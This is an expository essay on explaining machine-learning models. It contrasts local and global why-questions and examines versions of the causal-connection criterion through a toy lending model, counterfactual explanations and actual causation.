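# What makes a good explanation of a learned model: questions about single predictions, questions about overall behaviour, and the requirement of a causal connection

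## Learned models and the why-questions people ask about them

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are set by training on data. Lenders use such models to score applications, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk. People ask two kinds of question about the outputs. A local why-question concerns one output for one input, such as why the model refused a particular application. A global why-question concerns behaviour across many inputs, such as why the model refuses the applicants it does. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to answer both. Its researchers disagree about what a good answer must contain, particularly whether it must cite what the output or behaviour really depends on (the causal-connection criterion).

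### What training produces

Supervised learning, one important form of training, starts from examples with known answers. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes its parts. The dataset consists of pairs, each an input and its correct output, such as a photograph and the word "cat". The model computes a function that turns any input into a prediction. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the correct outputs, and an optimisation procedure changes the parameters to reduce this loss. For neural networks, the procedure is usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them. Developers normally keep back part of the data as a test set, and a model generalises if it also predicts well on that set.

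A neural network can learn to recognise cats without anyone writing down a rule for doing so. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights (the parameters that scale the signals passing between its units). Its owners can read every weight and replay every operation, but Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

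ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single image, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018, *Explaining Explanations*). They judge explanations on two scales. Completeness is how accurately the explanation describes the system and lets people anticipate its behaviour, and interpretability is whether a person can follow it. A printout of all the parameters and operations would be complete but almost useless to a reader. Räz considers a fuller account that adds the training data and the whole training process, and says it would not be an explanation because nobody could grasp it.

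*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) treats an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. Under this definition, a model is explainable if some representation of it is accurate, makes sense to the audience and serves the purpose. The printout is accurate, but it fails the other two tests for nearly everyone.

For some tasks, a shorter description can clearly do better. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Lillicrap and Kording know of no comparable rules for Go, and they suspect that much of what a capable network stores is detail about a complicated world, which no summary will shorten much. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes the more hopeful position that, although there may be no satisfying description of every network, it is reasonable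 to expect one more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a description a thousand times shorter than ResNet's parameter list could still contain 50,000 numbers.

Lillicrap and Kording advise studying the training recipe, which people understand. That helps an engineer who wants to build the next network. It does little for someone whose loan application was rejected, because the same recipe would produce a different model from different records. That person doesn't need a summary of the whole model either, because their question is only about their own application.

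### Why-questions and their contrasts

The vocabulary for analysing such questions is older than machine learning. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, divided an explanation into the explanandum, the sentence that describes what needs explaining, and the explanans, the sentences that do the explaining. For example, when a mercury thermometer is put into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it climbs. The explanandum is that the mercury drops, and the explanans is that the heat reaches the glass tube first, that glass expands when heated, and that the expanded tube has more room in it. Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to be true, to contain general laws, and to logically imply the explanandum.

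Those conditions are too permissive. Trigonometry gives the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun. It also gives the height of the pole from the shadow, but few people would accept that the shadow explains the pole's height. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) lists this symmetry among the faults that led philosophers to other accounts of explanation, several of them causal.

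Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, tells a story in which a tower's shadow helps explain the tower's height. A nobleman has killed the maid he loved, and he builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he first told her he loved her. For van Fraassen, context decides what is relevant to an explanation. A defender of causal accounts can reply that the nobleman's wish for the shadow came before the tower and caused him to build it that high.

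Van Fraassen's more lasting contribution is his analysis of why-questions. He holds that an explanation answers a why-question, which has a topic (the fact in question), a contrast class (the alternatives to that fact) and a relation of relevance (the sort of reason the questioner wants). One person may ask what circumstances led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Another may ask what motive he had for eating it rather than refusing it, and Eve's offer is not enough to answer that question.

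Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and found that in everyday talk people ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without naming the alternative. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it shut, but a poor one if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action.

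Changing the foil can also change which cause explains the fact. In an example Lipton discusses in *Making a Difference*, a drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food explains why the famine is in India rather than elsewhere. Lipton proposes that the explanation must cite a difference, meaning a cause of the fact that has nothing corresponding to it in the case of the foil.

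A loan applicant may ask why the model refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her and approved her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. Her late payments do not explain the contrast with the neighbour if the neighbour paid late too.

Not every why-question has a foil. Räz gives the case of someone who wants to know which inputs led to the decision, or which model the lender used. He also sees a risk in insisting on contrasts. A person who asks only what change to her application would have reversed the decision takes the model for granted, when her best complaint may be that the lender should have used another one. That seems right, and it is reason enough to say only that why-questions usually involve a contrast.

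Context therefore strongly influences which question someone is asking, but it need not have as much influence on which answers are correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* point out, one could argue that once the contrast is explicit, whether a proposed explanation accounts for it is an objective matter.

Hempel and Oppenheim also noticed that people ask "why?" about general laws as well as particular events. The corresponding division in machine learning is between global and local explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as their local example, and suggest that global understanding matters more when the aim is science or detecting bias. An answer to one kind of question may not answer the other. In a loan example from *Learning Global Probabilistic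 Explanations* (2026), income is a good local explanation for one applicant because the model will probably reach the same decision for anyone with that income. Income may still explain little about the model as a whole if its outputs elsewhere depend on combinations of features.

### The model and the world

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, insists that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works. The two are easy to confuse. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of global understanding is knowing the key features that govern galaxy formation, which is knowledge about galaxies rather than about a model. A model could predict galaxy formation well from features that do not govern it.

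Kim and Doshi-Velez's (2017) conference tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, described a medical case that has become the standard warning. Researchers had built models to predict patients' probability of death, and one pattern in the models linked asthma to a lower risk from pneumonia. Doctors had considered the asthmatic patients high risk and treated them aggressively. The model gives an asthmatic patient a low score because it counts asthma in the patient's favour, but an explanation of why those patients did well has to mention the treatment. A hospital that mistook the first explanation for the second might withhold the care that had kept such patients safe.

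Räz separates understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. Both are legitimate aims, and scientists often want the second, using the model to find structure in their data. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts the field's questions into those about data, models and decisions, and argues that all of them are causal questions, to be answered using a causal model of the relevant system. Even if that is right, we have to decide which system is relevant before looking for its causes, and for a refused applicant that system is the lender's model.

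She may also want to know whether the refusal was a good decision. Miller calls an answer to this question a justification, and notes that it need not describe how the decision was made. A lender could defend a refusal with good reasons that played no part in the decision.

### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

Some models are simple enough for people to read directly, and Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should rest on these. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People turn to post hoc explanation for black boxes, using a separate method to explain the finished model, often a second, simpler model that imitates it. In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu call readable models intrinsically interpretable, and note that both intrinsic interpretability and post hoc explanation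 can address either single predictions or the model as a whole.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as accurately, and a judge can read it in a few seconds. The COMPAS questionnaire is also so long that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error.

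Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age or income, where Räz accepts that readable models can be expected to perform about as well as black boxes. Rudin herself grants that deep learning brought major gains for images, and that interpretability is much harder even to define for them. Post hoc methods dominate current practice, according to *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), because people can apply them to many kinds of model without altering the model's internal workings.

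### A lender's model

Even when people can read a model, they still have to decide which parts of its workings answer a particular question. A tiny example makes this easier to see, because anyone can check a proposed explanation against the model's rule.

A lender's model receives three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. L stands for late payments, H for high debt, and P for living in certain postcodes. The model refuses an applicant if L = 1 or H = 1, or both, and approves everyone else. It ignores P. With parameters 1, 1 and 0, it could compute (1 × L) + (1 × H) + (0 × P) and refuse whenever the total is 1 or more.

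In the lender's records P always equals L, so everyone with late payments lives in the marked postcodes, and nobody else does. Half the applicants have L = 1. H is independent of L and equals 1 with probability one half. There are therefore four equally common kinds of applicant, and the model refuses three of them. Ana and Ben are among the people it refuses.

| L | P | H | Share of applicants | Output | Example |
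|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | approve | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | refuse | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | refuse | Ana |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | refuse | Ben |

The records contain no applicants whose P and L differ, although the model would give an output for them. A model that used P in place of L would give the same output as this one for every recorded applicant. Finding out which model the lender has requires reading its parameters or testing it on invented applicants.

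Ana's local question is why the model refused her rather than approving her. A global question about the same model is why it refuses some applicants and approves others in the pattern that it does. An answer to Ana's question can cover only her own three inputs and what the model would have done had one of them been different. The global question needs an answer that also holds for applicants unlike her, so it may have to include facts that made no difference to her refusal, such as the effect of high debt on someone who has always paid on time.

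## What the causal-connection criterion requires

"Causal-connection criterion" is a label for the requirement that there be a real dependence between an explanation and the thing it explains. Authors word this requirement differently, and some demand more than others. Philosophers arrived at it long before learned models existed, through examples in which someone correctly derives a fact without explaining it.

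### Derivations that fail to explain

Hempel thought an explanation shows why people could have expected an event, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. Deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow meets that standard, yet the pole would have been just as tall on a cloudy day, when it cast no shadow.

Some derivations fail to explain because they run in the wrong direction, and others because they rest on something irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two well-known examples of irrelevance. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not get pregnant. All table salt that a witch has touched with her wand dissolves in water, and she has touched this sample of salt, so it dissolves in water. The premises are true and the conclusions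 follow, but the pills and the wand made no difference.

Wesley Salmon, the philosopher who devised the pills example, concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. He wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, disagree that an irrelevant detail is fatal to an explanation. They think that mentioning the witch makes a good explanation of the dissolving salt worse, but that it is still an explanation. Claiming that *only* hexed salt dissolves would ruin it, because that claim is false. Tolerating irrelevant details causes a problem when someone asks a contrastive question. If the lender tells Ana that the model refused her because she paid late and lives in a marked postcode, she cannot tell which of the two mattered, and she might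 move house for nothing.

The direction of explanation in the flagpole case reverses when the fact to be explained is a program's output. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, points out that if an algorithm calculates a pole's height from its shadow and the angle of the sun, the shadow explains the answer. Entering a shadow of 5 metres instead of 10 changes the calculated height. The right direction therefore depends on which system produced the fact, and for a model's output that system is the model.

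Statistics alone are not enough to identify the direction or the relevant factors. Salmon had earlier proposed that a factor is relevant to an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability. In the lender's records, the model refuses everyone with P = 1 and half of those with P = 0, so the postcode is relevant by this test. L passes with exactly the same figures, and knowing both facts about an applicant adds nothing to knowing either one. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, illustrates the problem with a gun. The bang and the muzzle flash occur together because both depend on the firing, but neither depends on the other. To find out what depends on what, someone has to change one thing and see what follows, or have good grounds for saying what would follow.

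### Interventions

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation and explanation on changes of this sort, which he calls interventions. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value while leaving alone everything that does not depend on it. His formal definition gives four conditions for I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch: at certain values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends only on I.
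3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a path that does not go through X.

Suppose X is what people eat and Y is how long they live. Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions studies of this kind that go wrong by ignoring income, which may be the real reason people with a certain diet live longer. Assigning diets by lot, and making sure people keep to them, satisfies all four conditions. The lot determines what people eat, overrides their own preferences, affects how long they live only through their diet, and is unrelated to their income. Paying people to eat better would break the third condition, because they could also spend the money on doctors.

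For Woodward, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, whether or not anyone carries it out. His minimal explanation of why Y has the value y consists of a generalisation G, which relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. G must give the value y for Y when an intervention sets X to x. For at least one other value of X, x′, G must also correctly give the different value, y′, that Y would take if an intervention set X to x′.

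This last condition rules out the counterexamples to Hempel's account. Taking away John Jones's pills would not make him pregnant, so no generalisation about the pills can satisfy the condition. Shortening the shadow, for instance by raising the ground it falls on, would not alter the pole either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes explanations of this kind as answers to questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

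The condition is also quite weak, since G has to hold for only one alternative value and may fail for others. Hooke's law, for example, gives the force of a spring correctly over a certain range, but fails when the spring is stretched so far that it breaks. A rule about a learned model may similarly hold only for Ana and a few applicants like her. That could be enough to answer her local question, but not a global one.

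### Buijsman's definition for algorithms

Buijsman adapts this account to learned models. Let b be the algorithm and X₁ the input whose output someone wants to understand. An explanation is then a generalisation G such that

G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε

where ε is a margin of error chosen beforehand, and there must be at least one other input X₂ such that

G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε and b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂).

G's output must be close enough to the algorithm's in the actual case and in at least one case where the algorithm gives a different output. The lender's model has only two outputs, so G must match it exactly in both cases. "Refuse if L = 1 or H = 1" passes for Ana because it gives the right output for her and for an otherwise identical applicant who has always paid on time.

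Buijsman includes the second case because a rule can predict outputs without giving any reason for them. Fong and Vedaldi, who work on image recognition, propose that an explanation is a rule that predicts a model's response. Their example is a rule that a classifier answers "robin" for exactly the images in the set of robin images. Buijsman replies that a child who asks why a bird is a robin does not want a long list of robins. "It has a distinctive red breast" is a better answer, partly because it implies that a bird without one would be called something else.

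He includes the generalisation because a single alternative can be true without helping people understand what happened. If the Earth had been much heavier, a baseball would have dropped to the ground before reaching the window, and the window would not have broken. This does not help anyone see why the window broke unless they know the laws that connect the two cases. For the same reason, he thinks counterfactual explanations, which only describe a changed input that would have led to another output, are not enough by themselves.

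As it stands, however, the formula accepts rules that it should exclude. For example, the rule "refuse if P = 1 or H = 1" gives "refuse" for Ana, as the model does, and both give "approve" for an applicant with L, P and H all at 0. The rule therefore satisfies every condition in the formula, even though the model does not use postcodes. This happens because the other applicant differs from Ana in L as well as P.

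Woodward's account excludes the rule because it requires the second case to result from an intervention on the variables that G mentions. An intervention on P and H would leave Ana's L at 1, and the model refuses everyone with L = 1. Buijsman presumably intends the same restriction, since he is applying Woodward's account and wants explanations to match what happens inside the algorithm. It is safer to state in the definition that X₂ must be reachable from X₁ by changing only the features that G cites.

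### Three versions of the criterion

On this reading, Buijsman's definition expresses the **input-dependence version** of the criterion, which requires an explanation to cite input features that would change the output if they were changed.

The **internal-path version** requires an explanation to cite the steps inside the model that produced the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a requirement of this kind in its definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do. It counts only explanations that are falsifiable and causal-mechanistic, meaning that they trace how the parts bring about the behaviour. The idea comes from the new mechanists, a group of philosophers who mostly had biology in mind. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia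 of Philosophy notes, this does not reveal how the drug works.

The **source version** requires the process that produces an explanation to respond to the model's workings. Grimsley describes a system that lacks this connection. Harrison and colleagues recorded people playing the video game Frogger, pausing periodically to ask them to explain what they had just done. They trained one network on these remarks and used it to explain the moves of another network that played the game. The explaining network produces what a person might have said in a similar situation. It does not report the state of the playing network, so it could produce the same remark about a different player that made the same move for a different reason.

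An explanation can satisfy one version and fail another, as four possible explanations of Ana's refusal show.

| Explanation | How it came about | Input-dependence | Internal-path | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She had late payments." | An analyst changes her inputs one at a time and reruns the model | yes | no | yes |
| "She had late payments." | An employee who has never examined the model guesses | yes | no | no |
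| "The total reached 1." | An analyst prints the total during the run | no | yes | yes |
| "She had high debt." | A tool traces the calculation but has the labels of L and H swapped | no | no | yes |

The employee's guess is true, and Ana could act on it. But the employee would have said the same thing if the lender's model had used her postcode, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the employee's word. The faulty tool's reports do change when the model changes, but they are wrong, so an explanation can depend on the model and still be false.

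The internal-path version also distinguishes between models that the input-dependence version cannot tell apart. Suppose another program checks late payments first, refuses at once if L = 1, and checks debt only if L = 0. It gives the same output as the lender's model for every possible input, so no experiment on the inputs could distinguish the two. Yet the lender's model adds Ana's debt into its total, while the other program never reads it. This difference matters to an engineer who suspects a mistake in how the program handles debt, though Ana has no reason to care about it.

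Even the input-dependence version needs care with someone like Ben, whose late payments and high debt would each have been enough for a refusal.

### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

People often judge explanations by their fidelity, which is how often a simplified model gives the same output as the model it stands for. The rule "refuse if P = 1 or H = 1" agrees with the lender's model on every record, so its fidelity on those records is 100 per cent. But it agrees with the model much less when we intervene on Ana's inputs.

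| | L | P | H | Rule "P or H" | Lender's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| P set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | approve | refuse |
| L set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse | approve |

If Ana believed the rule, she would expect a different postcode to get her the loan, but changing her postcode would have no effect. She would also expect a clean payment record not to help, even though that is what she needs to get the loan.

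Fidelity depends on which inputs people use to measure it. Three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, and the rule and the model disagree only on the two altered versions of Ana, so the rule's fidelity over all eight is 75 per cent. A rule that agreed with the model on all eight would also be right about every intervention on the inputs, because any intervention produces another of the eight. The difference between fidelity and dependence would therefore disappear if someone could test every possible input. But thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, and a tester who uses only the lender's records will never see an applicant whose L and P differ. Even complete agreement would not show that the rule and the model reach their outputs in the same way, since two programs can give the same outputs through different steps.

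Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person receiving it. One aim of the Frogger project was to reassure people that the network playing the game had good reasons for odd-looking moves. Grimsley objects that the project's remarks describe only how the network could have reached a move, and thinks that high-stakes decisions call for an account of how the system actually reached them.

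A true explanation can also be implausible. Buijsman mentions an image classifier that labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a "banana". It labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Explaining the "banana" label by the shovel's colour sounds absurd, but the explanation is true because the label did depend on the colour.

Meeting the criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be useful. Some methods highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. Buijsman denies that these pictures are full explanations, because they do not show how the pixels affect the output, but he still values them. If they show that a system for recognising tanks relies on the sky, its developers know that something is wrong. A table listing a model's output for every possible input would satisfy his definition but be almost useless to a reader.

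He deals with the table by treating his definition as a minimum and ranking the explanations that meet it. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet patch. "Because the patch was red" is a better explanation than "because the patch was scarlet", since it also applies to crimson patches. By the same reasoning, "mostly yellow" may be a better explanation of a wrong "banana" label than a list of the exact yellow pixels.

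### Whether a model has causes

All of this assumes that something in a model causes something else. Yet a learned model is a function, and it is odd to speak of causes in a function. The square root of 9 is 3, but 9 does not cause 3. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) accepts this objection and revises his earlier account to meet it. He gives two arguments for his conclusion.

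One argument starts from the fact that textbooks define machine learning systems and their training in mathematical terms. Mathematicians have also proved that several kinds of neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions. Buijsman infers that such a system is first and foremost a mathematical structure that approximates a function. He adds that people who ask for an explanation want to understand this function rather than the physical processes that compute it. Since mathematical structures have no causes, an explanation of the system cannot cite any.

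The other route starts from the fact that a machine learning system is software. Software is not identical to the copy running on a particular computer, because it could run on many others. A running copy can also go wrong, so there is a standard it can fail to meet. Buijsman therefore sides with philosophers who regard software as an abstract specification that people create for a purpose. He finds an older proposal, that software is both abstract and concrete, hard to make sense of. If the system is an abstract specification, it strictly speaking contains no causes, although each step of a physical run causes the next.

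Erasmus and colleagues disagree. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories by breast tissue density. When a hospital used it, the network agreed with expert assessments 90 per cent of the time. They count feeding the image into the network and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between nodes, the small units that make up each layer, as causal interactions.

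These terms come from a later theory of Salmon's, in which explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and collisions that led to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon recognised a causal process by its ability to carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, so the moving ball counts as a causal process, but a moving shadow does not, because a change in its outline lasts only while someone keeps making it.

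Salmon's terms suit the computer chip better than the network. A node is a place in a calculation, and its value could be stored anywhere in the computer's memory, so nothing like a baseball travels from one node to the next. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an explanation could describe the circuits instead, but they think it can normally stop at the nodes and layers, which is sensible. A description at that level is very close to the specification Buijsman has in mind, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether to call the explanation causal, and less about what it should contain.

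Woodward's account offers another way to keep the word "cause", because it does not require anything to carry a mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on such an account, explanations of computations are causal provided that they correctly describe how the outputs vary under interventions on the inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this position and treats programs and neural networks as causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each from the values of others. The lender's total and its rule for refusing become two such equations:

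S = (1 × L) + (1 × H) + (0 × P)

Y = refuse if S ≥ 1, and approve otherwise

L, H and P have no equations because their values come from the application. To work out the effect of an intervention, we replace a variable's value or equation with the chosen value and recalculate the variables that depend on it. Setting Ana's L to 0 makes S equal 0 and Y "approve". Setting S to 0 directly also makes Y "approve", but L stays at 1. Setting Y to "approve" changes neither S nor L.

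But Woodward also describes explanations that he considers non-causal because the link between the factor and the result is mathematical. The standard example is Königsberg, where nobody could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Engineers could have made such a walk possible by rearranging the bridges, but a theorem determines which arrangements allow it.

Ana's case contains both kinds of link. The step from L = 0 and H = 0 to a total of 0 is arithmetic. The step from entering those values to the lender's computer displaying "approve" is physical, and a faulty memory chip could make the computer display "refuse" instead. The function would not explain that refusal. So it seems best to choose the kind of explanation according to the question. Someone who asks why the machine displayed a particular word wants to know the causes, while someone who asks why the model gives that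 output for those inputs may be satisfied with the calculation.

### Dependence without causes

Buijsman keeps the interventions from Woodward's method but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input had been. Counterfactuals in mathematics can be puzzling, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman borrows a solution from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who allow impossible worlds and compare them by their similarity to the actual world. "If A, then B would follow" is true if some world where A and B both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds without B.

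Questions about a different input rarely need special treatment, because the answer is what the same model outputs for that input. As Buijsman says, the easiest way to find that output is usually to run a copy of the model.

Buijsman then goes through Woodward's four conditions with the word "cause" removed. First, the imagined change is a change in the chosen variable. Second, the new value no longer depends on whatever set the old one. Third, a change to the input can affect the output only through the function. Fourth, the person making the change must ensure that it has no connection with other parts of the system. He thinks changes to an internal part of the model can also satisfy these conditions.

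Grimsley denies this for deep networks, arguing that nobody can disentangle one node's value from all the others. This seems wrong for an ordinary digital model, because a programmer with access to it can overwrite one node's value, leave the earlier values as they were, and recompute the later ones. A separate problem is that the number of nodes makes it hard to know which of these experiments would be worth doing.

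Direction is a more serious problem for Buijsman, as the flagpole example shows. Equations work both ways, so he needs a reason why the input explains the output and not the reverse. Some philosophers reply that an input determines its output, while many different inputs could produce the same output. Marc Lange answers that this ambiguity disappears with enough detail. For example, if a mother shares 23 strawberries equally among three children, each gets 7 and 2 are left over. Anyone who knows those results can calculate that she started with 23.

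Buijsman admits that Lange's point is stronger for learned models, because programs can search for the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. For Ana, the only single change that leads to approval is setting L to 0. "If the model had approved her, she would have had no late payments" then looks just as true as "if she had had no late payments, the model would have approved her."

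Buijsman gets the missing direction from the order of execution. A program's instructions compute later values from earlier ones. If someone overwrites the result of Ana's application at the end, the late payments on her form don't change. He considers this order part of the specification, but he is also willing to ground it in the causal order of the steps when the program physically runs.

Buijsman's solution fits the view of a model as software much better than the view of it as a function. A function pairs inputs with outputs and has no order of execution. The lender's model and the program that checks late payments first compute the same function by different steps. If a learned model were only its function, an explanation would have no direction to recover and no internal path to cite. He therefore needs the model to be a specification of steps.

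He also concedes that the order of execution does not help with every explanation of a model's general behaviour. According to one theorem, three common measures of fairness between two groups cannot all hold at once, except in special cases such as equal base rates (equal shares of people for whom the correct answer is yes). The theorem explains why a model that is fair by one measure turns out unfair by another, and it doesn't mention any step in a program. The explanation still describes a kind of dependence, because the conflict could disappear if the base rates were equal. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, also defends non-causal but counterfactual explanations, which relate a network's behaviour to its topology, the pattern in which its parts are connected.

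Who is right about causes makes little difference to Ana's question. People on both sides would find that setting L to 0 changes the output and setting P to 0 does not, and they would reject the "P or H" rule. The input-dependence version of the criterion therefore holds on either view. The internal-path version also holds, as long as the model computes its output in steps, as well as being a function from inputs to outputs.

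The source version does require a causal connection. A person or a machine produces an explanation at a particular time. A stored parameter file or a run of the program can influence how they do it, but an abstract specification cannot. The source version must therefore refer to the copy of the model that the lender used. An analyst who examines last year's release is using a method that responds to the wrong copy. If the lender has since retrained the model, the analyst's explanation of Ana's refusal will be right only by luck.

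## Why did the model give this output?

Ana is asking about a single event, the model's refusal of her application. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates claims about particular events from general causal claims. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. "Thirty years of heavy smoking gave David cancer last year" is a claim about one event, and it could be false even though the general claim is true. An actual cause is a cause of a particular event. High debt makes the lender's model refuse people, but it is not an actual cause of Ana's refusal, because she does not have high debt.

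Lawyers often look for actual causes with the "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By this test, Ana's late payments were a cause of the model's output, but her postcode was not.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this kind of reasoning into a standard format for explaining automated decisions. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without anyone having to describe the inside of the model. A counterfactual explanation has this form:

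*The model returned score p because variables V had the values (v₁, v₂, …). If V had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …), and every other variable had stayed the same, the model would have returned score p′.*

For Ana, V is L, its value is 1, the alternative value is 0, and the scores p and p′ are "refuse" and "approve".

Usually many different changes would produce the desired output, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Given a person's actual inputs x and a desired output y′, they search for the altered inputs x′ that minimise

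λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d measures how far x′ is from x. They keep increasing λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. For d they suggest adding up the changes to the features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance between people's values and the median value). A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot.

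The model approves only two of the eight combinations of inputs, those with L and H both at 0. For each feature, half the applicants in the lender's records have a 1, so the median is 0.5, everyone is 0.5 away from it, and changing the feature adds 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 to the distance. Changing Ana's L gives a distance of 2, and changing both her L and her P gives 4, so the closest counterfactual changes only her late payments.

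This answer describes someone who has always paid on time and lives in a marked postcode, and the records contain nobody like that. Wachter and colleagues warn against unrealistic counterfactuals. Changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier give a completely different label, apparently because the altered pictures are slightly unlike any real image. Buijsman reports that later researchers limit the search to inputs that are plausible given the training data. A strict limit would give Ana the wrong answer, because the only approved applicants in the records also have a different postcode from hers, so the explanation would include moving house. A counterfactual should describe a possible applicant, but not necessarily one the lender has already seen.

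The choice of distance can also change the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance-exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. With ordinary squared distance, the search raised the grade average to an unrealistic 5.3 and the exam score to 28.9, and changed the student's race to white. With the distance described above, it left the grade average unchanged, raised the exam score to 33.5, and again changed the race.

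The white students' counterfactuals never included a change of race, although the same network produced their scores. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant. A correct counterfactual meets the input-dependence version of the criterion because it identifies something the output depends on, but it need not identify everything the output depends on.

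### When two reasons are each enough

Ben has late payments and high debt. If we set L to 0, the model still refuses him because of his debt. If we set H to 0, it still refuses him because of his late payments. By the but-for test, neither factor is a cause of the refusal. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more factors are each enough to produce the same result.

The search for a closest counterfactual still works for Ben. The result changes both L and H, at a distance of 4, and correctly implies that he needs to fix both. But it does not show whether his late payments were a cause of the refusal, which he may need to know. If he proved that the late payments belonged to someone else, the lender could truthfully reply that the mistake made no difference. The lender could have said the same if the mistake had been about his debt.

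*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) uses a hiring example to show how the but-for test can miss discrimination. One person rejects every religious applicant, another rejects every applicant who is not religious, and a rejection from either is enough. The first person rejects a religious applicant because of her religion, yet her religion is irrelevant under the but-for test because she would also have been rejected if she had not been religious.

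Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause that can handle such cases. It has three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. In some permitted scenario, changing the proposed cause would have prevented the outcome.
3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

The definition has three variants, which differ in which scenarios they allow. Under the original and updated variants, we may imagine, with some restrictions, that other variables had different values from their actual ones. If we imagine that Ben's debt was low, his late payments decide the outcome, so they are a cause. His high debt is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

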